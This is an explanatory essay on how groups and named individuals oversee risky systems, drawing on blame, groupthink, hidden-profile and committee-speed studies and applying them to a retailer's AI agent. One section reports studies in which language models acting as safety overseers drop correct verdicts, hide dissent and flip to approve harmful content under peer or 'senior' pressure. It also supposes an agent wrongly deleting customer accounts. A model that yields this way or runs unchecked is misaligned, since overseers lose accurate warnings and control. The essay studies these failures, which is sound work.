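Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can escape punishment by letting someone else decide. Students in Zurich shared 20 points, worth about $2.40 each, in groups of four. The first player could give everyone five points, or take nine, give nine to the second player and leave one for each of the other two. In some sessions, the first player could instead hand the decision to the second. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

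The table shows how many points they took away on average after an unfair split. The last row comes from a version in which the first player could leave the choice to a die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
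| A die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first players seem to have anticipated this. When nobody could punish them, 17% delegated, compared with 56% when somebody could. In another version, played over ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

However, delegation didn't make unfair splits more common. With punishment, 39% of groups ended with an unfair split when the first player could delegate, and 38% did when they couldn't. The second players also feared punishment, and many chose the fair split. Blame still affected the result after it moved to another person, as long as that person had a real choice.

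Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that observers blame people according to how much each one raised the chance of the bad outcome. Suppose a committee would approve a dangerous release 90% of the time, a cautious engineer would approve it 30% of the time, and the chief executive takes the decision from the engineer and gives it to the committee. This raises the chance of a release by 60 percentage points, and the committee's approval adds the last 10, so by this measure the chief executive gets 60/70, or 86%, of the blame. In the experiment, the measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, more than measures based on unequal results or unkind intentions.

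But people don't always judge so carefully. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, gave the second player only a choice between two unfair splits. Delegating ruled out a fair result, so the first player should have taken all the blame. Yet first players who delegated received less punishment than those who chose directly, and the powerless second players received more punishment than if they had not been involved. A company could shift blame to an oversight committee by letting it choose only between two bad options.

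Blame-shifting can also backfire. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame* that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily. They attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the message.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) compared people deciding alone with people deciding in groups. Participants in Bonn could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. Others made the same choice at the same time in groups of eight, responsible for eight mice, all of which died if even one member took the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

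Of the 124 people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of the 128 in groups. In a second experiment, where taking €10 destroyed a donation to a charity for children with cancer, 39.7% of people deciding alone took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When those groups played again, the share who took it rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

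Every group killed its mice, but mostly because of the rule. Even if members had taken the money only 46% of the time, a group of eight would have had less than a 1% chance of saving them. The more interesting finding is the change in individual behaviour, which the researchers attribute to people's belief that their own choice wouldn't matter. People who thought their choice was likely to decide the result were much less likely to take the money. Outside observers who read the instructions gave similar estimates, which suggests the belief wasn't just an excuse.

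In a version of the charity experiment where people chose in turn, about 95% took the money when someone before them had already destroyed the donation, compared with 32% when it was still intact.

A simple version of the Falk and colleagues model applies to the retailer's overseers. Someone who weighs only consequences will take a harmful option if they mind the harm no more than g/π, where g is their gain and π is the chance that their choice decides the result. Here the gain is avoiding a quarrel with the sales department. If stopping a faulty agent takes three of five votes, and each of the other members votes to stop it 80% of the time, one member's vote is decisive with probability 6 · 0.8² · 0.2², or 15%. That member will let the agent run unless they mind the deletions more than about 6.5 times as much as the quarrel. If any one member can stop the agent, π falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%,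 and the threshold rises to 625 times.

This is another reason to expect effort to fall most when any one member can stop the agent. The effect should be smaller in practice, because almost everyone in the experiment overestimated their influence, and about 18% of those who were sure they had no influence still refused the money.

### Does naming one person improve decisions?

A company could remove the excuse by naming one person to answer for the agent, but that person may focus on protecting themselves. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people think when they expect to justify their decisions. Accountability sometimes reduced biases, sometimes made no difference, and sometimes made them worse. People thought more carefully mainly when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a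 well-informed audience whose views they didn't know and who cared how they had reached the decision.

In an earlier experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, people who knew their audience's views tended to adopt them. People who had committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it. Only those who had made no commitment and didn't know the audience's views became more self-critical.

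This suggests that the manager who approved the retailer's agent is a poor choice to decide whether to stop it, because stopping it would mean admitting a mistake. An owner who reports to the sales director will probably learn to think like the director. But Tetlock warns in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that accountability to too many bodies can cause "analysis paralysis".

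The owner's decisions also depend on which mistakes other people blame them for. If failing to stop a faulty agent (a missed stop) costs $99,000 and stopping a sound one (a false stop) costs $1,000, the company should stop the agent whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. In general, the threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false stop and M that of a missed one. An owner who is blamed equally for both mistakes will wait until the chance is 50%, while one who is blamed only for missed stops will stop the agent if there is any chance of a fault.

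Judging the owner on how they decided rather than on the outcome would reduce this problem. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews psychological experiments that support this approach but notes blind spots in them. One risk is that the owner will fill in forms carefully and neglect the agent.

### The British attempt to end collective excuses

British banking has tested individual accountability on a large scale. After the financial crisis and the scandal over Libor, an interest rate that traders had manipulated, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with members from both houses. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that top bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Regulators rarely got past what the commission called an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility".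 The commission called the argument that everyone took part in a decision and so no individual was to blame "the Murder on the Orient Express defence" (quoted in New Statesman, 2013).

Regulators already had to approve senior bankers individually, but the commission thought this gave a "largely illusory" impression of control because nobody had assigned specific responsibilities to specific people. It wanted a named senior person for every key responsibility, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. If regulators took successful action against a bank, those people would have to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The commission also proposed making reckless misconduct a crime.

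CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm's commentary, argued that because boards usually take key decisions collectively, it was unfair to hold individuals criminally liable and require them to prove that they had acted reasonably. Parliament still created a criminal offence, but the government dropped the reversed burden of proof, so regulators still have to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

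The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016 for banks, and reached insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in December 2019. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must keep a map showing who is responsible for what. Firms must certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for the job. Conduct rules cover almost everyone else. Boards and committees still take decisions, but a named manager also answers for each important area.

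The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were describing their own staff to their supervisor, which was assessing its own policy. It also can't separate the regime's effect from that of earlier scandals and fines. Researchers could learn more by comparing misconduct at banks between 2016 and 2019 with misconduct at firms the regime hadn't yet reached, such as fund managers, although these differ from banks in other ways.

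Regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime, perhaps because managers are behaving better or because cases against individuals are still hard to prove. One case resembles the problems companies may have with AI. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not reach their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A supplier in the same banking group ran the system, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to check the supplier's assurance that it was ready. The regulator fined him even though TSB's board had approved the move.

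In July 2025, the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden and removing yearly certification from the legislation. Proposals for AI have been cautious. In 2022, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how firms treat customers, asked whether firms should give one senior manager specific responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought the existing responsibilities were enough. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

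### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island accident, in which a control-room light misled operators about whether a valve had closed, and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected.

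In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and some months earlier had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was only partly a scapegoat, since she had been looking at her phone and could have braked. But the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the inattention that comes from monitoring a mostly reliable machine.

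An owner of the retailer's agent could end up in a similar position, because other companies may control the cause of a failure. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that provides the underlying model, the one that builds an agent on it, and the one that uses the agent. If the provider changes the model overnight, the agent's owner may not know and may be unable to reverse the change.

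People who want named owners and people who fear scapegoats agree that whoever answers for a system needs the power and information to match that responsibility. Without them, that person could fairly offer Thompson's two excuses, compulsion and ignorance. The person the retailer names as the agent's owner should therefore be able to stop the agent without permission, see its log in time to act, and refuse a supplier's update. If the company won't give the owner these powers, it should name the executive who already has them.

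## Do groups silence the doubts that would have stopped a mistake?

An owner with the power to stop the agent still has to learn that something is wrong, and the person who knows may keep quiet, like the junior committee member who had read the log. Irving Janis thought governments made some of their worst decisions this way.

### Janis and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200. President Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the plan for almost three months. They assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape into the Escambray Mountains, which were about 80 miles away across a swamp.

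After the Bay of Pigs invasion failed, Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of his argument, Janis rejects stupidity as the explanation because the advisers were among the most talented people ever to serve an American government. He thought they valued agreement too much. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then on the White House staff, had written to Kennedy opposing the invasion but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told him to stop pressing the point because the president had made up his mind.

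In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972, revised in 1982), Janis argues that cohesion is the main condition for groupthink. The risk grows if the group is cut off from outsiders, has members with similar backgrounds, lacks a set method for weighing options, or has a leader who announces a preference early. It grows further under stress, when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

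Janis lists eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and consider their opponents weak or stupid. They censor themselves, take silence for agreement and press objectors to be loyal. Some, like Robert Kennedy, act as "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome views.

Janis's other examples of failure were the neglect of warnings before Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Korean and Vietnam wars, and the Watergate cover-up, which, according to EBSCO, he came to consider his best example. He compared these with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During the missile crisis, Kennedy told his advisers to challenge every proposal, split them into subgroups and stayed away from some of their meetings. Many of them had also advised him on the Bay of Pigs, so their cohesion can't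 by itself explain why one decision went badly and the other went well.

### How well the theory has held up

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which made it easy to find symptoms of groupthink in the failures. Later researchers have done little to test his theory. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, counts fewer than two dozen studies between 1972 and 1998. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, calls the evidence small but growing and thinks the theory has been most useful as a source of ideas. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that experimenters had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results. According to an article in The Psychologist, researchers hold at least four views of what "groupthink" means.

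Cohesion has had the least support in these tests. In 1977, Matie Flowers reported that groups proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leaders encouraged discussion, but that cohesion made no difference. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored historical accounts of Janis's own cases and found that poor procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. However, an experiment by Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues in the same year found that cohesive groups made worse decisions when they also felt threatened.

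In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents and participants' memoirs, and concluded that much of the new evidence contradicted Janis. He thought that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had mainly been weighing how each option would affect them politically. Kennedy, for example, had inherited the invasion plan from Eisenhower and would have looked weak if he had cancelled it. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) still emphasises group pressure, but attributes the Bay of Pigs and Watergate to a "runaway norm" that escalated within the group.

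For a company, this means that friendly overseers aren't necessarily a problem. There is stronger evidence for worrying about a chair who announces a verdict before anyone else has spoken.

### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can also miss a fault when its members feel no pressure or loyalty, because they talk mostly about what they all already know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the group together has enough information to find the right answer but no single member does.

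Suppose all five of the retailer's overseers know three reassuring facts: the agent passed its tests last month, it is deleting no more accounts than a year ago, and its costs are on budget. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't.

| Overseer | What only this person knows |
|---|---|
| Safety | The archive hasn't grown |
| Customer support | Twelve customers can't log in |
| Engineering | Someone edited the agent's instructions on Friday |
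| Operations | Last night's backup failed |
| Sales | The supplier has just updated the model |

The five overseers all know the same three reasons to let the agent run, and each knows one reason to stop it that the others don't. If every reason counts equally, all five would vote to let it run before any discussion, although together they have five reasons to stop it and three to let it run.

Discussion may not solve this, because shared facts are more likely to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it 30% of the time, a fact known to all five comes up with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, while a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. On average, the overseers will hear 2.5 reassuring facts and 1.5 worrying ones, so they will probably let the agent run.

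Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this design in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best choice on the full evidence. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided the facts so that each member's share favoured someone else.

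*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a 2025 study of discussions led by AI, describes a further bias in which people tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer and discount evidence against it. Experiments suggest that, because of this discounting, nearly half of groups would still fail after exchanging every relevant fact.

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned facts that all members knew far more than facts that only some knew, a gap of about two standard deviations. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Meeting in person or by computer made no difference.

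This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for groupthink, but most of it comes from experiments with invented problems, in which participants often didn't know that their colleagues had different information. Real overseers know, for example, that the support manager hears from customers, and they can ask what those customers are saying.

### Three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank. According to a case study by NASA (2013), the foam was up to 27 inches long and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage.

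Bob Page, who led the group studying the film, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit, and Hale agreed to look into it. NASA and its contractors also formed a team of engineers to assess the damage. On 21 January, a contractor's manager, Bob White, made the second request, to another NASA manager. The team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, made the third, emailing his superior to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

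By 22 January, managers had approached the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then asked colleagues whether anyone had an official requirement for the images. Nobody she asked did, but she didn't ask Rocha's team, and she ended the request.

Rocha wrote another email, calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and recalling the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but never sent the email, later explaining that he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads. On 24 January, his team presented an analysis with large uncertainties. A manager summarised it to Ham's team as showing that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

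The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, in a chapter reprinted by Spaceflight Now, at least eight "missed opportunities" besides the three requests. It considered NASA's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), also by the board, adds that safety staff often accepted critical risks without adequate evidence. Foam had struck many earlier flights without disaster, so managers came to regard it as a repair problem. The board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally somebody would have to prove it was safe, which in the terms used for AI systems meant that NASA had dropped its default halt.

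Janis's theory explains little of this. The engineers and managers weren't a close-knit group, and the engineers did voice their doubts. Those doubts weakened as they passed up the chain of managers, and Rocha suppressed his strongest objection out of respect for rank. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

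### When the overseers are language models

Experiments show that language models often give up correct answers when other models seem to disagree. A company that replaced some of its five overseers with models might therefore still lose doubts that would have stopped a mistake, even though models have no careers to protect.

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 480 cases, such as a suspicious bank transfer, and asked them to approve, block or refer each one. Four copies of a model judged each case alone, then again after reading vague comments that the researchers had written to hint at a wrong answer. Accuracy fell for every model, from 78% to 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77% to 29% for the small Qwen 2.5 7B. In 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, at least three of the four copies were right alone but at most one was still right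 after reading the comments.

Models yield more to their peers when they can't check the answer themselves. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 models that their peers all agreed on a wrong answer. The models abandoned 23% of their correct answers to general multiple-choice questions for the peers' answer, and 71% of their correct answers to factual recall questions. An overseer that reads a summary of a log but can't inspect the log is in a similar position.

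In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), peer pressure caused many false alarms but few additional misses. Six models labeled content as safe or unsafe, and the majority vote decided. When six simulated peers abstained, the panel wrongly flagged 43% of harmless items. When the peers all called a harmless item unsafe, it flagged 100%. When they called a harmful item safe, its miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. But when a single "senior" reviewer called harmful content safe, Qwen 2.5 7B reversed 99% of its correct verdicts, while two other models reversed none.

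Those peers followed a script, but in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 20 models talked to one another. The researchers had given 16 of them private views that opposed the group's norm. Across eight kinds of model, 64% to 94% conformed in public, and one model's objection rarely led others to object.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out how much silence a group can tolerate. Suppose that nearly everyone starts with the wrong answer. A member who disagrees with the majority hides it with probability c, and a member who hides a disagreement comes to adopt the majority's answer with probability a. When members speak openly, the dissent they hear makes some of them reconsider, which corrects answers at a net rate γ. Each round multiplies the correct minority by

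1 − c · a + (1 − c) · γ,

so the minority grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the group can recover as long as its members hide fewer than 55% of their disagreements. If a is 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

They then estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit. Telling the models that an honest lone dissent was worth more than agreement reduced hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Models that reason before answering hid less, but they adopted the majority's answers more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. Hussain and Nielbo, by contrast, found that reasoning helped models both resist wrong peers and accept right ones, but only on questions they could work out alone, which no member can do in a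 hidden profile.

Most of these models were small or older, so stronger ones may conform less. But Hussain and Nielbo found no link between a model's size and its tendency to conform.

Human overseers who consult several models face a related risk. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied too heavily on panels of AI advisers that agreed with one another, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

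### A lone decision-maker has nobody to object

Defenders of shared oversight can reply that a single operator never hears an objection. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports that people who had only their own share of the facts chose correctly 12.5% of the time. After group discussion they chose correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. The groups shared information badly but still did better than people who knew only part of it.

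The same researchers tested 15 language models. Groups in which each model had only some of the facts averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single models that had all of them. A company can often give one model the whole log, so it has less reason to divide the evidence among several.

Kennedy had sole authority to approve the Bay of Pigs invasion, and Ham ended the request for images herself. Both came close to being the single accountable person that critics of committees want, yet people below them still kept quiet. A lone operator who never hears from the support team misses the same information, even without meetings where people stay silent.

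### Which remedies work

An old remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the option the group favours. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that genuine dissenters stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate.

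The effect of assigning a devil's advocate varies between language models. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. Hussain and Nielbo found that five instructions against conformity, including a devil's advocate instruction, also made models more likely to reject peers who were right. With the best published instruction, models kept 7.9 more of every 100 correct answers but accepted 15.3 fewer of every 100 corrections.

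A lone dissenter usually has more influence among people than among language models. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people with one ally gave in to a wrong majority only a quarter as often as people with none. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), how often small and medium-sized models conformed barely changed until their allies approached a majority of the seven peers. Large models conformed a little less with each additional ally.

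Asking for written views before the discussion seems more promising, but it matters what people write. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that group members who learned one another's preferences first paid less attention to the facts and made worse decisions. The retailer's five overseers would all vote to let the agent run, but they would see five reasons to stop it if, instead of a verdict, each wrote down what they knew that the others might not.

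Li and colleagues tested similar rules on 18 tasks, with four copies of a model in each group.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| One agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent offers one or two facts and a reason the leading option may be wrong | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent reveals everything at the start | 93% | 98% |

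Summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less than the other procedures did, probably because a secretary can record only what somebody mentions. Real overseers can't reveal everything they know, so the third procedure is more realistic.

Showing members one another's verdicts can still help when they were right to begin with. Sheshanarayana and colleagues showed each agent what the others had decided alone, and most models returned almost to their original accuracy. The verdicts also gave the agents new evidence about the answer, so the recovery may not be entirely due to correcting their beliefs about one another.

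Letting any member halt the system helps someone like Rocha, who has a strong doubt but would otherwise have to persuade a superior. It does little for the overseers in the hidden-profile example, because each sees more reasons to continue than to stop. It could also be unusable with AI overseers. When judging alone, Hu and Qu's models wrongly flagged 36% of harmless items on average. If six such models erred independently and any one could halt the system, they would stop it for about 93% of harmless items.

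The Columbia board recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It also wanted NASA to routinely photograph every shuttle in orbit, so that no engineer would have to ask. The retailer could likewise compare the archive with the deletions automatically every hour and send the result to all five overseers.

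## Are groups slower than individuals? What experiments found

Hamilton thought it beyond dispute that a group acts more slowly than one person. The economist Alan Blinder came to a similar view as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, where a committee sets interest rates. He and John Morgan then tested it in the laboratory and were surprised to find that groups of five were no slower than individuals and made better decisions (*Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, working paper 2000, journal article 2005).

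### A hidden change in a simulated economy

In their main experiment, students who had taken a course in macroeconomics managed a computer model of an economy. They tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2% by setting the interest rate in each of 20 periods. At some point in the first ten periods, the computer permanently raised or lowered demand. The players had to work out when this happened, and in which direction, from figures that also moved at random.

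The model has two equations, where U is unemployment, π is inflation and i is the interest rate, all in per cent:

U(t) − 5 = 0.6 · (U(t−1) − 5) + 0.3 · (i(t−1) − π(t−1) − 5) − G(t) + e(t)

π(t) = 0.4 · π(t−1) + 0.3 · π(t−2) + 0.2 · π(t−3) + 0.1 · π(t−4) − 0.5 · (U(t−1) − 5) + w(t)

G is the hidden change, which starts at zero and jumps to 0.3 or −0.3, while e and w are random noise between −0.25 and 0.25. If G rises and the players do nothing, unemployment falls and inflation starts to climb. With the interest rate fixed, higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, which pushes inflation up further. A late response therefore makes it harder to bring the economy back to its targets. Players lost a point for every tenth of a percentage point by which they missed either target. They also lost ten points each time they changed the interest rate, a penalty added because students in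 trials had changed it almost every period.

Blinder and Morgan ran 20 sessions with five students in each. The students played alone and then together, so the experiment compared the same people in both settings. Blinder and Morgan measured speed as the number of periods between the hidden change and the first move in the interest rate, so it reflected how much data the players wanted before they acted.

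Groups moved after 2.30 periods on average and individuals after 2.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups' first move was in the right direction 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. Groups also scored higher, with 88.3 points against 85.3. Their timing varied less, which matters when overseeing a dangerous system because the slowest responses cause the worst losses.

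A simpler experiment gave almost the same result. Students drew coloured balls from a computerised urn that began half red and half blue, and had to say which colour had become 70% of the total after a hidden change. Groups guessed 6.60 draws after the change and individuals 6.40, which was again not a significant difference. But groups were wrong 10.7% of the time and individuals 15.7%.

Requiring all five students to agree didn't slow the groups much either. In the urn experiment, unanimous groups needed slightly fewer draws than groups that decided by majority, and in the simulated economy the two rules did about equally well. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually agreed immediately. These results give some support to unanimity, but all five students earned the same score and wanted the same result, so nobody had a reason to hold out, unlike the departments in the earlier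 example of the repair bill, which each gained by doing so.

### What the measure leaves out

The students could take as long as they liked over each decision, and the economy didn't change while they talked. Blinder and Morgan didn't record the time, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock in the urn experiment. They thought this was irrelevant to central banks, because the length of a meeting about interest rates doesn't matter.

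The scoring also rewarded patience. In the urn game a correct answer earned 60 points and each extra draw took away only one. Blinder and Morgan chose this ratio partly because students were eager to guess early. A group that restrains hasty members will do well in such a game, but it might do worse if waiting carried a larger penalty.

In 1997, a committee at the Bank of England took over interest-rate decisions that one minister had made for years. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, who worked at the Bank, repeated the experiment in *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005) with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. The average score was 68 in committee and 41 alone. Practice explained part of this gap, since students improved as they went on, but even in the last four rounds they averaged only 51 alone. The study confirms the finding about quality, but it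 doesn't test the one about speed because the researchers didn't report how quickly the committees reacted.

The experiment also showed that a committee can decide without meeting. In half of the committee rounds, the students sat at separate computers and typed in the interest rate they wanted, and the computer applied the middle one of the five. They could see one another's earlier votes but couldn't talk. These silent committees scored 69 and committees that could talk scored 67, which was not a significant difference. The retailer's overseers could vote from their phones in the same way. But the students all saw the same figures. If each overseer held a different piece of evidence, as in the hidden-profile example, the group would miss that evidence by voting without explaining their reasons.

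Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, tested 252 students at Berkeley in groups of four or eight. Groups again took as long as individuals to react, about 3.3 periods, and scored higher, at 86.6 against 81.1. Half of the groups had a leader, the student with the highest score when playing alone, who spoke for the group, broke ties and earned double. Groups with leaders scored no higher and reacted no faster. The members' average ability predicted a group's score better than the leader's ability did.

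Blinder and Morgan limit this result to problem-solving tasks and say leadership might matter more in a crisis. They add that they would not send an army platoon out without a commanding officer.

### When a heart stops

Doctors usually know how to treat a cardiac arrest. They need to give chest compressions and, if the heart rhythm allows it, an electric shock. Each minute of delay lowers the patient's chance of survival. In *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2009) studied how teams at a simulation centre in Basel handle this.

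Researchers put 300 physicians into 100 teams of three and gave each team a nurse, who acted only on request. The patient was a life-sized mannequin that talked and breathed until its heart stopped two minutes after the first physician came in. In half of the teams, chosen at random, all three physicians were there from the start. In the others, one was there and the other two came from the next room when the heart stopped. One team's video recording failed, which left 99 teams.

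| Average time after the heart stopped | Team already together | Team formed on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| First useful treatment | 24 seconds | 43 seconds |
| First electric shock | 67 seconds | 107 seconds |
| First dose of adrenaline | 157 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Compressions or shocks during the first 180 seconds | 124 seconds | 93 seconds |

The researchers estimate that a 40-second delay in the first shock raises the death rate by about 5%. Some of the delay occurred because two physicians still had to walk in. But every team was complete within 20 seconds, so their absence probably doesn't account for all of it.

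The rest seems to have gone on getting organised. Both kinds of team made about 43 remarks in the first three minutes. The teams that were already together made about 20 that decided something or gave an instruction, and the improvised teams made 14. The improvised teams made more remarks about questions such as what to do next.

A second trial by the Basel group, published in 2010, tested whether training helps. It put 237 medical students in teams of three through a simulated cardiac arrest, then gave some teams a short lesson on leadership and the others a lesson on the correct position of the arms and shoulders. Four months later, the teams taught leadership started resuscitation after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 67 for the other teams. They also kept it up for 120 of the first 180 seconds, against 87 for the others. However, only 23% of them positioned their arms and shoulders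 correctly, compared with 59% of the other teams.

*Human factors in resuscitation* (Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues, 2010) describes the ten-minute leadership lesson, which taught students to decide what to do, give each colleague a task, speak briefly and clearly, and make sure everyone followed the procedure.

Both trials show that a team loses time when it has to organise itself during the emergency, and that a little preparation recovers some of that time. Neither trial included a rescuer working alone, so they can't show that a team is slower than one person.

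### Fast decisions in eight computer firms

Managers' decisions take much longer. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt used interviews and company records to study how the top management teams of eight small computer companies made decisions such as whether to launch a new product or find a partner. Some teams took less than four months, while others took more than six, and sometimes over a year.

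The fast teams looked at more information and more options, contrary to the common advice for deciding quickly. They followed current figures on sales, stock and cash closely and met often to discuss them, so they already knew how the company stood when a problem arose. They also compared several options at once, which showed the weaknesses of each and left them with a fallback if one failed. The slow teams tended to examine one option at a time and relied more on forecasts and long studies.

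The most useful difference between the teams was how they handled disagreement. The fast teams discussed an issue and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive and the manager whose department was most affected decided, using what the others had said. Slow teams often waited for a consensus, or until a deadline forced one. The fast teams' method lets a group advise without giving each member a veto, much as Madison's council would have advised a president who could overrule it.

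A study of eight companies from one industry can't prove much, and successful executives may remember their decisions as quicker and better informed than they were. Eisenhardt also found that the fast firms performed better, but firms that are doing well may find it easier to decide. Still, her account fits Blinder and Morgan's result. If a group already has the information and a way to end an argument, adding members doesn't necessarily slow it down.

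### Why the results differ

A group's response time includes both the wait for evidence and the time it takes to organise itself. The laboratory economy experiments measured only the wait. If a period is three months, 2.30 periods is about seven months, and a day of meetings adds little. The retailer's agent, however, makes a change every 20 seconds. If the overseers needed as many entries in its log as the students needed draws from the urn, a group would wait 132 seconds and an individual 128. During a five-minute discussion, the agent would change another 15 accounts, far more than it would in the four extra seconds the group waits.

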